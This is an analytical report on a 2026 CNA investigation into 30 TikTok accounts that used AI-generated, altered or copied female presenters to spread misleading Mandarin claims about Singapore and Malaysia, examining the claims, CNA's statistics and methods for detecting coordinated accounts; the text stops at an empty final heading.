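# The 2026 CNA investigation into AI-generated women spreading false claims about Singapore and Malaysia on TikTok

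## Singapore, Malaysia and Mandarin-language videos on TikTok

On 13 July 2026 the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, an investigation of 30 TikTok accounts. The accounts had posted more than 550 videos in Mandarin, and the speaker in nearly all of them was a woman who had been generated with AI, altered or copied. CNA found that about 500 of the videos made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, and that these drew more than 3 million views in total.

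### CNA and its owner

CNA is a 24-hour English-language news channel with a large website. It is still narrowly the most-used online news source in Singapore. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Singapore* country page, 47 per cent of respondents had used it in the past week, and 78 per cent of those who knew the brand rated its news as trustworthy.

CNA is state-owned. It is part of Mediacorp, Singapore's only free-to-air television broadcaster. Temasek Holdings, the state investment company, owns all of Mediacorp, and the Minister for Finance owns all of Temasek. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament that the government allocated Mediacorp about S$380 million a year over the five financial years to 2025 (MDDI, 2025).

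*Mediacorp*, a profile by State Media Monitor, a project that tracks government control of broadcasters, reports that Temasek, CNA's ultimate owner, appoints every Mediacorp director and that no statute guarantees editorial independence. Mediacorp journalists told the project about extensive vetting before publication and caution about race, religion and national institutions. However, the broadcasting code requires due impartiality, and Temasek maintains that the government does not direct its business decisions. The profile treats the overlaps between board and state as structural and does not allege any particular intervention. Temasek's holdings also include PSA International, which runs Singapore's main container terminals. Some of the TikTok videos predicted the port's ruin, so CNA's ultimate owner was among their targets. That is a reason to read CNA's choice of subject and its suggestions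 about motive with some care, but it gives little reason to doubt the simpler findings, since anyone with the videos can check whether two accounts used the same script.

CNA has a team for this kind of work, CNA Verify. In a November letter from its editor-in-chief, CNA (2026) distinguished the fact-checking that any newsroom does from the team's work, which is to investigate disinformation operations, particularly those that target Singapore. Investigating an operation involves checking whether a claim is true and also asking which accounts are posting it, what they have in common and who might be running them. The Reuters Institute page describes a CNA unit that uses AI, data analysis and open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from publicly available material).

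Teo (2026), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, told Parliament on 2 March that CNA "will set up a digital verification team", as an example of how her ministry would strengthen fact-checking in public service media. However, the editor's letter in November reviewed the team's first year, so the team may already have been working when Teo said CNA would set it up.

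### TikTok, Douyin and the feed

ByteDance, a technology company based in Beijing, owns both TikTok and Douyin. It launched Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok for other countries in 2017. The two apps look much alike, but they are separate services. TikTok does not operate in mainland China, where people use Douyin. A video on one app reaches the other only if somebody uploads it again. Anybody can do that, so a clip made for viewers in China may reach viewers in Malaysia with little sign of where it came from.

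TikTok's Chinese ownership does not establish who posts political material on the platform or whether that material serves Beijing. Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* describes AI-generated videos of anti-government rallies in China that never took place, which drew hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok after the Chinese actor Yu Menglong died in September 2025.

TikTok provides the videos with an audience. On older social networks, people mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. TikTok opens on its "For You" feed, which software assembles for each user, largely from accounts the user has never heard of. The software estimates how likely the user is to watch each candidate video to the end, like it, comment on it or share it, and then ranks the videos. It bases these estimates on the user's past activity, the video's caption, sound and hashtags, and, to a lesser degree,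 settings such as language and country. TikTok has said that an account's number of followers is not a direct factor.

A brand-new account can therefore find a large audience for a single video. Its operator loses little if TikTok closes it, because a replacement starts from nearly the same position. A shopkeeper in Penang who lingers over one Mandarin clip about shipping is likely to get another, perhaps from a different account, without searching for either. The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025), an article on AI-made personas, describes the result as inauthentic material delivered at scale, but adds that many such accounts have very few followers.

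TikTok is a substantial source of news in Singapore, but not the main one. Mothership (2026), a Singapore news site, reported that 22 per cent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey used TikTok for news in 2026, compared with 40 per cent for WhatsApp, 38 for Facebook, 35 for YouTube and 29 for Instagram.

### How many people could follow the videos

No single census figure gives the number of people who read Mandarin in Singapore or Malaysia, but several figures indicate a range. The Singapore Department of Statistics counted 4.04 million residents (citizens and permanent residents) in the 2020 census. Of these, 74.3 per cent, or about three million, were ethnic Chinese, though by no means all of them use Mandarin every day. The department's *General Household Survey 2025* (2026) updates the census mid-decade. The department's tables show that the share of residents aged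 five and over who mostly spoke Mandarin at home fell from 29.9 per cent in 2020 to 26.6 per cent in 2025, while the share who mostly spoke English rose from 48.3 to 58.1 per cent. Mandarin is therefore the main home language of roughly a million residents.

Far more can understand it, because schools teach Mandarin to ethnic Chinese pupils as their "mother tongue". The Star's *Use Singlish at work?* (2026) describes a survey in which about eight in ten Chinese respondents said they spoke Mandarin well or very well. Applied to three million people, that share gives an upper figure of about 2.4 million. Nearly 77 per cent of literate Chinese residents aged 15 and over can read two or more languages, presumably English and Chinese for most of them, but viewers only need to understand spoken Mandarin to follow a video with a speaker. These figures leave out Singapore's non-residents, who numbered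 1.64 million in 2020 and include many workers and students from China and Malaysia.

Malaysia had 32.4 million people in its 2020 census, and ethnic Chinese made up 23.2 per cent of citizens, or just under seven million people. Ethnicity is again only a proxy for language, but a better one than in Singapore, because the Malaysian state supports Chinese-medium primary schools and most ethnic Chinese families send their children to them, as do many Malay and Indian families. Malaysia's Mandarin-speaking public is probably more than twice the size of Singapore's. Its political position also differs, because most Mandarin speakers in Malaysia belong to an ethnic minority, while most in Singapore belong to the majority.

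### China, the port and race

Singapore left Malaysia in August 1965 and became a mostly ethnic Chinese city-state between two much larger neighbours with Muslim majorities. Its leaders tried hard not to look like an outpost of China, and opened diplomatic relations with Beijing only in 1990, after Indonesia had restored its own. China has since become Singapore's largest trading partner, but Singapore still buys American weapons and gives American warships access to its bases. The videos that CNA examined repeatedly suggested that Singapore's fortunes depend on China. The trade makes this sound plausible, but it is an affront to a country that has insisted on making its own choices for sixty years. For ethnic Chinese Singaporeans, it also raises the old question of where their loyalties are supposed to lie.

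The port is a sensitive subject for more practical reasons. Singapore is the world's second-busiest container port, after Shanghai, but it has almost no hinterland of its own. Most of its business is transshipment, which means moving containers from one ship to another. Shipping lines can take this business elsewhere, as Denmark's Maersk did in 2000 when it moved its regional hub from Singapore to Tanjung Pelepas, a new Malaysian port nearby. Plans for a canal or land route across southern Thailand have also come and gone for generations. One of the network's false reports, about a new route that bypasses Singapore, plays on existing worries about losing this trade.

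Race is a sensitive subject in both countries. In her March speech, Teo said Singapore's diversity makes it "particularly vulnerable" to falsehoods that erode trust. *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space* (Hamzah, 2026) reported that three months later the government blocked 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, that suggested Indians were overrunning the country. *Disinformation campaigns out of China* (Zachariah, 2026) attributes posts that disparage Singapore and its minorities to independent content creators in China.

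In Malaysia the argument centres on the Bumiputera (Malay for "sons of the soil"), the Malays and indigenous peoples who make up about 69 per cent of citizens. Article 153 of the constitution protects the "special position" of the Malays and of the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo, and lets the government reserve a share of civil service posts, scholarships and business licences for them. These preferences grew much larger after race riots in Kuala Lumpur in May 1969. At the time, most Malays were poor farmers, and Chinese and foreign firms held much of commerce. Under the New Economic Policy of 1971, the government aimed to reduce poverty among all Malaysians and end the association of race with occupation. One target was to raise the Bumiputera share of corporate ownership from about 2 per cent to 30 per cent by 1990. The policy formally expired that year, but its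 successors kept many of the preferences, including reserved university places, an advantage in public contracts and discounts on new houses.

Defenders credit these policies with creating a Malay middle class and keeping the peace. Critics, many of them Chinese Malaysians but some of them Malays, say that the benefits go disproportionately to people with connections and that the preferences drive talented people abroad, very often to Singapore. The dispute also contributed to the separation of 1965, since Singapore's leaders had campaigned for a Malaysia without racial privileges, and comparisons between the two countries are therefore often politically charged. Some of the videos blamed slow development in Malaysia on policies that discriminate against its ethnic Chinese, according to Thairath Online's summary of CNA's findings, *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads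 Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). Unlike an invented diplomatic trip, this claim concerns real policies, and economists and politicians disagree about how much harm they have done. A video can mislead by presenting one side of that argument as settled fact.

### Five terms

*Disinformation* is false or misleading claims spread on purpose. In an earlier investigation that the South China Morning Post carried, CNA applied the word to hundreds of Chinese-language YouTube videos with made-up stories that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was about to lose his position. *Misinformation* is the broader term, used when the intent is unknown or absent. The right term for a post can change as different people share it. The Star's article on AI personas mentions a claim that a baby had died after 20 vaccines, which a user reposted to a large Singapore group from a Facebook page that churns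 out AI-generated and stolen images. Whatever the page's owners intended, a parent who believes the story and passes it on is spreading misinformation.

An *influence operation* is an organised, usually concealed effort to shift opinion in a target population, often on behalf of a state. In the best-known case, employees of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed as Americans on Facebook and Twitter around the 2016 US presidential election.

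*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means that accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies and think-tank, described the same practice among five websites, with names such as zaobaodaily.com and malaydaily.org. The sites presented themselves as independent news outlets from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey but appeared, on partly circumstantial evidence, to belong to one network. TikTok's definition of covert influence operations, which the Philippine fact-checkers at Vera Files quote, begins with "coordinated, inauthentic behavior". The two terms are better kept separate, because a business that sells diet pills may run a hundred linked accounts under false names and have no interest in politics.

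A *deepfake* is video, image or audio made or altered with AI that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024) describes one that circulated in Singapore, in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, appeared to promote a cryptocurrency scheme in a television interview.

An *AI presenter* is an on-screen speaker whose face, voice or both have been generated or altered by AI. Unlike a deepfake, an AI presenter need not resemble a real person, but one made by giving a real woman's face a new script is also a deepfake. The US broadcaster VOA reported on TikTok accounts that used AI-generated videos of attractive blonde "Russian" women to praise ties between China and Russia and then to sell snacks and nutritional supplements. Wei-Ping Li, a fellow at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, thought the motive was more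 likely sales than state propaganda. AI presenters also have open and legitimate uses, and China's state news agency Xinhua introduced one in 2018. Mediacorp's newsroom has promised not to clone the voice or likeness of its own staff because, State Media Monitor reports, it believes doing so would make disinformation easier.

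## What CNA counted and what the videos said

CNA's investigation was a content analysis, a method in which researchers ask the same questions about every item in a collection and count the answers. CNA collected about 550 videos from the 30 accounts, dating from October 2025 to June 2026. In 98 per cent of them, the speaker was a woman the makers had generated with AI, manipulated or copied. Nearly nine in ten videos contained false or misleading claims.

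Nearly nine-tenths of a little over 550 videos is about 500, which matches the number of misleading videos in CNA's summary. CNA found no misleading claim in the other 50 or 60, and about a dozen videos had no AI-generated, manipulated or copied woman. The number of separate stories is probably a good deal smaller than 500, because the accounts reused one another's scripts. A script that appeared on six accounts would be counted six times.

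### Views per account and per video

On average, each account posted about 18 videos and drew about 100,000 views. Over nine months, that is two videos a month per account, or two a day across all 30 accounts. The pace was probably uneven, though. Cole (2026) reports in *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* that the videos went up in bursts.

CNA's total of more than 3 million views could cover only the 500 misleading videos or the whole sample. The average would be about 6,000 views per video in the first case and closer to 5,500 in the second.

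It matters more that 6,000 is a mean. TikTok's feed makes lopsided results likely, because it shows a video that holds its first viewers to many more people and one that loses them to almost no one else. Suppose ten of the videos had 200,000 views each. They would account for 2 million views, and the other 490 would average only about 2,000. The mean would still be 6,000, even though there could be hardly any videos with close to that many views. A count of 200,000 is plausible for this kind of material. Cole mentions an AI-made copy of an American conspiracy video that drew about that many, while the original had nearly 20 million, several times the total for CNA's whole sample.

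If a few videos drew most of the views, a fact-checker could deal with most of the problem by answering a handful of claims, but if the views were spread evenly, answering any one video would accomplish very little. The totals don't show which was the case. The median view count or a list of the most-watched videos would help to tell.

### The 98 per cent

Several outlets changed the 98 per cent figure when they repeated it. CNA's figure covers women who were AI-generated, "manipulated or copied", but Cole and The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) both wrote that 98 per cent were "AI-generated". A copied woman may be a real person whose footage the makers took from elsewhere, and a manipulated one may be a real person with an altered face or voice, so the share generated entirely with AI could be well below 98 per cent. Thairath Online mentioned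 the manipulated women but not the copied ones, and changed 98 per cent to "over 98%".

The News International also changed what the percentage refers to. CNA counted videos, but the article applies the figure to presenters and its subheading applies it to the network of 30 accounts. The figure cannot be a share of 30 accounts, because 29 of 30 is 96.7 per cent and 30 of 30 is 100. The headline extends the figure to fake news anchors on TikTok in general, most of whom CNA never examined.

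Cole made a different mistake by not mentioning that the 30 accounts were posting about Singapore and Malaysia. The article then introduces Singapore as a place that "faced a similar wave", citing at least 40 clips on Douyin and WeChat, so a reader would conclude that the main investigation concerned some other country. Cole's article and the one in The News International appeared on the same day and give much the same statistics in much the same order, so they should not count as two independent confirmations of CNA's work.

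### Claims about Singapore

CNA singled out several claims from the videos. These examples show the kinds of stories the presenters told, but not how often each came up.

The story that CNA called the most outlandish claimed that Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, had begged China and Indonesia not to let a new shipping route bypass Singapore's port, and had failed. CNA said this never happened. It is hard to document that a trip didn't take place, but a real one would have left plenty of records. Foreign ministries publish statements about their ministers' visits, and a failed appeal like this would have been major news in all three countries.

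The story also doesn't match how shipping works. Container lines choose their own routes, mainly on cost and time, and ships already sail directly between Chinese and Indonesian ports. Ships can avoid the Singapore Strait by passing through Indonesia's Sunda or Lombok Strait. Beijing and Jakarta can influence some of this through state-owned companies and port policy, but they have no single route to open or close at Singapore's request.

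The other claims about Singapore started from a real event. China brought the Hainan Free Trade Port into full operation in December 2025. Hainan is an island province off China's south coast, and businesses there can now import about three-quarters of all categories of goods without paying Chinese tariffs. Customs officers check goods sent on to the mainland. According to one video, this meant Singapore's dominance as a port was about to "collapse".

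Hainan's tariffs don't give shipping lines a reason to prefer it to Singapore. A container that only changes ships in Singapore incurs no import duty there, and nearly all the goods Singapore imports are tariff-free. The lines use Singapore because it lies on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, and because they can transfer containers there to ships bound for hundreds of other ports. Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres to the north, out of the way for a container going from Rotterdam to Jakarta.

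Hainan may still take some business from Singapore, perhaps in storing or processing goods for the Chinese market, but that would be far from a collapse. Singapore's port handled the equivalent of about 44.7 million twenty-foot containers in 2025, a record and 8.6 per cent more than in 2024. The port was therefore not already failing when Hainan's new customs regime began in the second half of December, though the 2025 figure cannot disprove a prediction about later years.

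A sceptical viewer who looks up Hainan will find that the free trade port did open fully in December, and may then trust the rest. The error is the unstated assumption that lower tariffs in Hainan would draw ships away from Singapore. A quick search is much less likely to expose that error, because recognising it takes some knowledge of why ships stop in Singapore.

Another video used ExxonMobil in the same way. The American oil company was closing a plant in Singapore, apparently the older of its two steam crackers, which break down oil products into the raw materials for plastics. The video's makers treated this as proof of Singapore's decline. The closure was bad news for the plant's workers and is some evidence about one industry. But petrochemical companies have also been closing plants in Japan, South Korea and Europe, because the world has more capacity than it needs, and much of the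 new capacity is in China. Singapore's whole economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2025.

CNA also described a set of videos built on the claim that Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, a statistic Singapore's officials like to cite. It is correct if you exclude Hong Kong, which Chinese statistics list separately and which accounts for far more investment. From this, the presenters argued that Singapore had prospered by aligning itself with China's rise, and implied that other countries should do the same.

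The statistic cannot support the argument that Singapore prospered by aligning itself with China. It measures investment from Singapore into China, so it is better evidence that Singapore had money to invest than of how it got that money. By 2013, Singapore's output per person was already about as high as that of the United States. Investing in a country is also different from siding with it. The United States is the largest foreign investor in Singapore, so the videos' reasoning would equally support the conclusion that Singapore prospered by aligning itself with Washington.

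In some of these stories, Singapore's economy is close to ruin, and in others it is a model for the rest of the world. China decides the outcome in all of them.

### Claims about Malaysia

Several videos blamed Malaysia's slow development on its treatment of ethnic Chinese, but whether it developed slowly depends on the comparison. It fell behind Singapore, where output per head in 2024 was more than seven times as high at market exchange rates. But Malaysia grew faster than most of the world. It is one of only 13 economies that averaged growth of 7 per cent or more a year for at least 25 years between 1950 and the mid-2000s. Malaysia's run lasted from about 1967 to 1997, and for most of that time the New Economic Policy or its immediate successor was in force. The country grew fastest in the decades when the government was expanding preferences for the Bumiputera, so those preferences are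 unlikely to have stopped it from developing.

An economist could still reasonably argue that the preferential policies held Malaysia back to some degree. The country might have grown even faster without them, and they may have led skilled people to leave. For a 2011 report on Malaysia's brain drain, the World Bank surveyed about 200 Malaysians living abroad, and 60 per cent named social injustice as a main reason for emigrating, second only to career prospects. The sample was small and consisted of people who had already left.

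It is much harder to argue that they explain the gap with Singapore. Singapore is a single port city, while Malaysia had a large, poor rural population at independence, spread across the peninsula and later northern Borneo. A video that attributes the whole difference to the treatment of ethnic Chinese is misleading, though a Chinese Malaysian who lost a university place to a quota may well think it closer to the truth than the government's version.

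### Limits of the sample

CNA's count puts the Malaysian argument and the invented diplomatic plea in the same category, "false or misleading". The figure of nearly nine in ten therefore doesn't show how many videos made false claims like the plea and how many presented one-sided arguments.

CNA disclosed the size and dates of its sample, gave examples of the claims and named outside experts who commented on them. It did not say how it found the 30 accounts, who classified the videos or whether the views came from people. Thairath Online, Cole and The News International did not give these details either.

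In academic content analysis, researchers usually write down their categories in advance and have at least two people classify the same items separately. They then report how often the two agreed, corrected for chance. This check matters more for the investment videos, where each sentence may be defensible and only the implication is wrong, than for the Balakrishnan story, which any two competent people would call false. Even if a second reader rejected 50 of CNA's 500 classifications, about four-fifths of the videos would still count as false or misleading.

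CNA is also a state-owned broadcaster judging claims about the state's record, which is a good reason to want an outside check. The checkers would need to understand Mandarin and know both countries' politics. Benjamin Ang (2026), who heads a national security centre at RSIS, has argued for trusted speakers who can debunk misinformation in the language and on the platform where it began. In CNA's report, he added that fact-checking in Mandarin lags behind fact-checking in English. TikTok has since closed two of the accounts, so outsiders can no longer view those on the platform.

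The choice of accounts affects the percentages more than any disagreement over individual videos. To uncover a network, an investigator might sensibly start with one suspicious clip, search for its wording, and collect every account that used the same script or sound. But if accounts are picked because they post misleading videos about Singapore, most of their videos will be misleading and about Singapore or Malaysia. If CNA worked this way, the 98 per cent and the nine in ten are sound descriptions of these 30 accounts, but they can't be used to estimate how common such videos are on TikTok, even among Mandarin videos about Singapore.

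To estimate the network's share of the whole conversation on a subject, researchers would have to start with a large collection of videos about it, whoever posted them, rather than with known accounts. They would then use software to look for groups of accounts that upload at nearly the same moments or repeat the same audio. A search that begins with known accounts may also miss part of the network. Thairath Online describes "at least 30" accounts, so there may be more, and any that TikTok had closed before CNA began looking would be difficult to find.

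The figure of 3 million views is the hardest to interpret. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, even if the person swipes away after a second, and someone who comes across six of the network's videos adds at least six views. The number of people must therefore be lower than 3 million, perhaps much lower. The total also isn't broken down by location, and a good part of the views could have come from Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, Australia or Canada.

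Some of the views may not have come from people. The YouTube videos that CNA had investigated earlier also drew millions of views, but experts thought bots or other automation could be responsible, according to the South China Morning Post. Outsiders can look for signs of automation in TikTok comments, such as hundreds arriving within the same minute or commenters whose usernames are all "user" followed by digits. But a program that only plays videos doesn't leave these signs. TikTok has device and location records that could show how many of the 3 million views came from people.

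## How the presenters were made and why the accounts looked connected

CNA described a factory-like system behind the videos. The script, voice, face and captions of a talking presenter can all be separate files, so a producer can reuse one and replace the rest. This saves work, but the same file may then appear on several accounts, where an investigator can find it.

### From script to talking face

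In April 2026 Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, explained how such videos are made on Channel 8, a Mandarin television channel in Singapore. According to the summary in NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026), a language model writes the script, and other software synthesises the voice and creates and edits the video.

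Two strangers who asked the same language model for a commentary on the same news would probably get similar texts, but hardly ever the same several hundred characters in the same order. A word-for-word match therefore means that somebody reused a finished text, not just that two people used the same software.

Text-to-speech software then turns the script into sound. Each synthetic voice has its own pitch, timbre and rhythm, so researchers can recognise it in videos with different scripts. Many systems vary the timing slightly each time they generate speech. If two videos match down to the length of the pauses, they probably contain copies of one recording.

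Animation software makes the face move using a picture of a woman and the finished audio. For each frame, about 25 a second, it estimates the mouth and jaw shape that fits the sound at that moment and redraws the face. Mistakes are easiest to see on *b*, *p* and *m*, which require closed lips. The head often stays nearly still because a single frontal picture shows little of how the woman looks from the side. Cole reports distorted lip movements and very little head movement in the network's videos.

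Those flaws are typical of a method that is no longer the best available. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated speech and picture together, with natural lip movements. Earlier producers had to add a voice-over afterwards and use special tools to match the lips to it. The network's earliest videos date from five months after Veo 3's release, so its makers could have used a better tool but perhaps preferred a cheap or familiar one. A presenter without visible flaws may also be AI-generated.

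Creators usually add captions last. If the editing software generates them with speech recognition, it may repeat the same wrong characters in every video that uses the same recording. Text inside a generated picture has different errors, such as the banner of nonsense words and the microphone labelled "The INFO Misisery" that the German broadcaster DW described in a fake newscast on TikTok.

Videos like these cost very little to make. Benjamin Ang's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn't* (RSIS, 2026) puts the cost of a 20-minute video at US$1 to US$2, including the script, voice-over and automated editing with captions, citing unnamed researchers. Ang was writing in February about an earlier wave of Chinese-language videos on YouTube and TikTok, some of which had only a voice-over on stock footage. At that rate, 5 to 10 cents a minute, the network's 550 videos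 would have cost between US$28 and US$55 in total if each ran for about a minute.

An animated face probably adds little to the cost. The hiring platform Second Talent lists a Chinese video service that offers more than 700 ready-made avatars and 40,000 voices, from US$12 a month. Nine months would cost US$108, if the cheapest plan allowed enough videos. A student could afford that, so the cost doesn't help identify who ran the accounts.

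Producers can also work without such a service. Tung said in July that these tools now run on an ordinary desktop computer, according to NUS School of Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*. A company that sells AI video online can refuse a request or put a hidden mark in the result, but not when the software runs on the producer's own machine.

### Invented, altered and copied faces

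An image generator produces an invented face from a description. The face belongs to no real person, so a reverse image search will lead only to other accounts that use the picture.

A video with an altered face starts with footage of a real person. Tom's Guide's *Uncanny valley on your FYP* describes accounts that download a creator's video, keep the voice and put a synthetic face over the original. The gestures look natural because a person made them, but the mouth may fall out of sync with the words. In a similar case, NPR's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken from a real creator* (2025) found two accounts that had AI personas repeat what other TikTok users had said. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, analysed videos from one of the accounts for NPR and concluded that they were AI-generated. Viewers of the copies never saw the creators' faces, but the creators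 still lost control of their work.

A copied face belongs to a real woman, shown either in reposted footage or in a picture that software has animated to speak a new script. She suffers the most direct harm, because viewers may believe that she holds the opinions in the video. Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told the news site Context that a deepfake may damage a woman's credibility even when audiences can tell it from a real image. Dad was speaking in late 2023 about abusive images of Pakistani women, which are far more humiliating than a clip about container shipping. However, a woman in Johor whose face appears in videos about the mistreatment of Chinese Malaysians could still have to explain them to her employer.

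A woman whose picture came from Douyin is unlikely to come across the copy on TikTok. TikTok's likeness-detection tool, launched in November 2026, is for politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). CNA's 98 per cent figure does not show how many real women the network used.

### The signs that linked the accounts

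According to Thairath Online, CNA found that the accounts reused scripts, voices and AI-generated faces and posted at similar times. Cole's summary of CNA's work adds that half the accounts shared the same audio recordings, that account names followed similar patterns and that videos went up in bursts. In CNA's own report, Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, says that users see the same narratives on different accounts without necessarily recognising a campaign.

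The value of the shared audio as evidence depends on what CNA meant by "audio". TikTok encourages users to add popular songs or sounds to their videos, and many unconnected people choose the same ones. *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,463 political videos from the two weeks before Germany's 2024 European Parliament election and found that about half of the accounts had used the same TikTok sound as another account at least once. If CNA's figure referred to background music, it would not be unusual.

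Shared speech is much rarer. The researchers found only 186 accounts with a spoken soundtrack that fully matched another account's, compared with 5,049 that shared a TikTok sound. They had transcripts for fewer than a quarter of the videos, so the true number of accounts with matching speech was probably higher, but the gap is still large. Cole's word "recordings" and Thairath Online's "voices" suggest that CNA meant speech. If so, a match on 15 of 30 accounts is striking, especially since each account had only 29 others to match. It would be less striking if CNA had found some of the accounts by searching for the audio.

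The same face on several accounts is better evidence of a connection than a similar face, particularly if the presenter has a different name on each account. Thairath Online refers to the same faces on several accounts, and Cole to presenters who looked similar but had altered voices. A resemblance proves little because image generators tend to produce the same smooth, symmetrical young woman when users ask for an attractive newsreader.

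A change of voice within one account can also give a persona away. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the "biggest tell" in the case it covered was that the persona's voice changed from one video to the next. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) mentions an avatar that had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the following day. At least 13 of the pro-Trump accounts also had the same ungrammatical sentence and the same row of flags and hearts in their profiles. Strangers are much less likely to make the same mistakes than to use the same common phrase, such as "proud Republican".

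Similar account names are weaker evidence of a connection, because anyone posing as a news channel will probably think of "news", "breaking" or the name of a country. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found 101 TikTok accounts that impersonated news outlets, many with generic names such as "breaking_us". A rare word or odd spelling that recurs across accounts would be harder to explain as coincidence.

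### How researchers test for coordination

Researchers looking for coordinated accounts usually draw a network in which each dot is an account. They draw a line between two accounts that have done the same unusual thing, such as posting the same speech, and make it thicker each time this happens again. They then look for dense clusters and inspect those accounts by hand.

Wohlert and colleagues compared speech by counting the changes needed to turn one transcript into another, so small transcription errors or a trimmed opening do not hide a match. For pictures, they took one frame every three seconds and reduced it to a short code that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. This worked for straight copies, but it missed videos that users had zoomed or reframed, and it matched unrelated videos because both contained long stretches of black screen. Videos of Mandarin newsreaders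 in front of the same stock studio could also produce false matches.

Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied similar methods to about 793,000 videos on the 2024 US presidential election. Their method gives less weight to common behavior, such as adding a popular hashtag. One cluster of 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags. The account names all began with the same candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and they posted one after another, less than five minutes apart.

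More than a third of that cluster's videos had synthetic voices. To sort the voices, the researchers turned each soundtrack into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Software then put the spectrograms into nine groups, each with its own type of voice. The same procedure could show how many synthetic voices CNA's 30 accounts shared, whatever the presenters looked like.

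Luceri and colleagues found no suspicious clusters when they compared transcripts, but Wohlert and colleagues found groups of accounts that other methods had missed. This is probably because Luceri and colleagues measured similarity of meaning, while Wohlert and colleagues measured similarity of wording. Two honest people talking about the same debate may make much the same points. CNA's identical scripts match in wording, which is the more useful kind of match.

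The German study also found that repetition was more informative than timing. Similar videos often appeared over a longer period, so a narrow time limit excluded much of a cluster. Common actions also happened close together by chance.

### Five matching days

Neither Cole nor Thairath Online gives the length of CNA's bursts or defines "similar times", but an example shows how much such evidence could be worth. The network's accounts posted about 18 videos each over nine months, or roughly one every 15 days. Take two of them, Account A and Account B, and suppose that they choose their days independently. Whenever A posts, the chance that B posts on the same day is about 1 in 15. The chance that this happens for five of A's posts in a row is

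(1/15)⁵ = 1/759,375,

or about 1 in 760,000. On that figure alone, coincidence looks absurd.

But an investigator with 30 accounts would notice a match between any of the 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 / 2), not just between A and B. If the investigator checks five consecutive posts for each pair, the chance of finding at least one perfect match rises to about 1 in 1,700. If the matches can fall anywhere among the 18 posts, a given pair has about a 1 in 185 chance of sharing five or more days. About two of the 435 pairs would then do so even if every account chose its days at random.

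Accounts that comment on the news also tend to post on the same days because they follow the same events. The opening of Hainan's free trade port, for example, would give any Mandarin channel about Singapore a reason to post that week. Suppose that B therefore posts on half of the days when A does. The chance of five matches in a row is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and about 14 of the 435 pairs would match on any particular run of five posts.

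In September 2024, Vera Files found 12 TikTok accounts that shared similar videos of Alice Guo over two days. Guo, a former Philippine mayor who had fled the country, had just been arrested in Indonesia. The accounts may have worked together, but her arrest alone would explain the timing.

Matching posting times would be better evidence than matching days. The same news may prompt two unrelated accounts to post on the same day, but it is less likely to prompt them to post within the same five minutes repeatedly. Even then, an investigator would have to allow for popular posting hours and for scheduling software that publishes exactly on the hour. It would also be wrong to multiply the odds of a matching day by the odds of a matching script, because someone who copies a video as soon as it appears will match both.

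### Copying, templates and agencies

Copying could explain much of what CNA found. The Star's *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026) describes three YouTube channels that posted anti-Indian videos, all with material from Douyin and other Chinese platforms. No evidence connected the channels to a single company. Edwin Tong, the law minister, said various foreign internet users had probably generated the offending posts "organically". If 30 people who want views all take scripts from the same popular Douyin channels, their accounts will share wording and sound. They will also post at similar times, because they are waiting for the same channels to post.

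The order of publication would help to distinguish copying from central production. If accounts copied a video, the original would have been posted before the other versions. The copies may also carry a leftover watermark, or have slightly worse sound because each download and upload compresses the file again. A central producer can publish several clean versions at once, with no earlier version anywhere. To check this, researchers would need the exact posting time of every version and would have to search Douyin as well as TikTok.

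Shared templates are a good explanation for the repeated faces but not for the repeated scripts. If 30 unconnected people each picked one of the 700 avatars on Second Talent's list at random, the chance that at least two would pick the same one would be about 47 per cent, again because there are 435 pairs. In practice it would be higher, since they would all be looking for an attractive woman who could pass for a Mandarin newsreader. The same goes for voices, because only a few of the 40,000 would suit the part. But choosing the same avatar and voice would not make two customers write the same script, and without the same script they could not end up with the same recording.

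An agency with many clients could produce every sign on the list. Its staff would use one library of faces and voices, name the accounts by a system and upload each day's videos in a batch. The accounts would then be coordinated in the ordinary sense, but they wouldn't need a common political purpose. Luceri and colleagues found a cluster in which the same person appeared in every video and all the usernames began with "hd.since". The accounts sold merchandise to both Republicans and Democrats.

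Even a very close match between videos may not show who runs an account. The Taiwanese research group IORG used speech analysis to find 106 pairs of videos with identical footage, pairing videos from an anonymous TikTok account called Two Tea Eggs with videos from Chinese state media accounts on Douyin. IORG judged that state media probably controlled the anonymous account, but could not identify which body did.

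The identical scripts and shared recordings are the strongest evidence that the accounts in CNA's network were connected. They show that the accounts drew on common material, and they make it very unlikely that 30 people worked independently. They are much weaker evidence that one operator uploaded all the videos, because someone could take the sound from another person's video and put a new face on it. Login and device records would be more decisive, but only TikTok has those.

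### How well people and software spot the fakes

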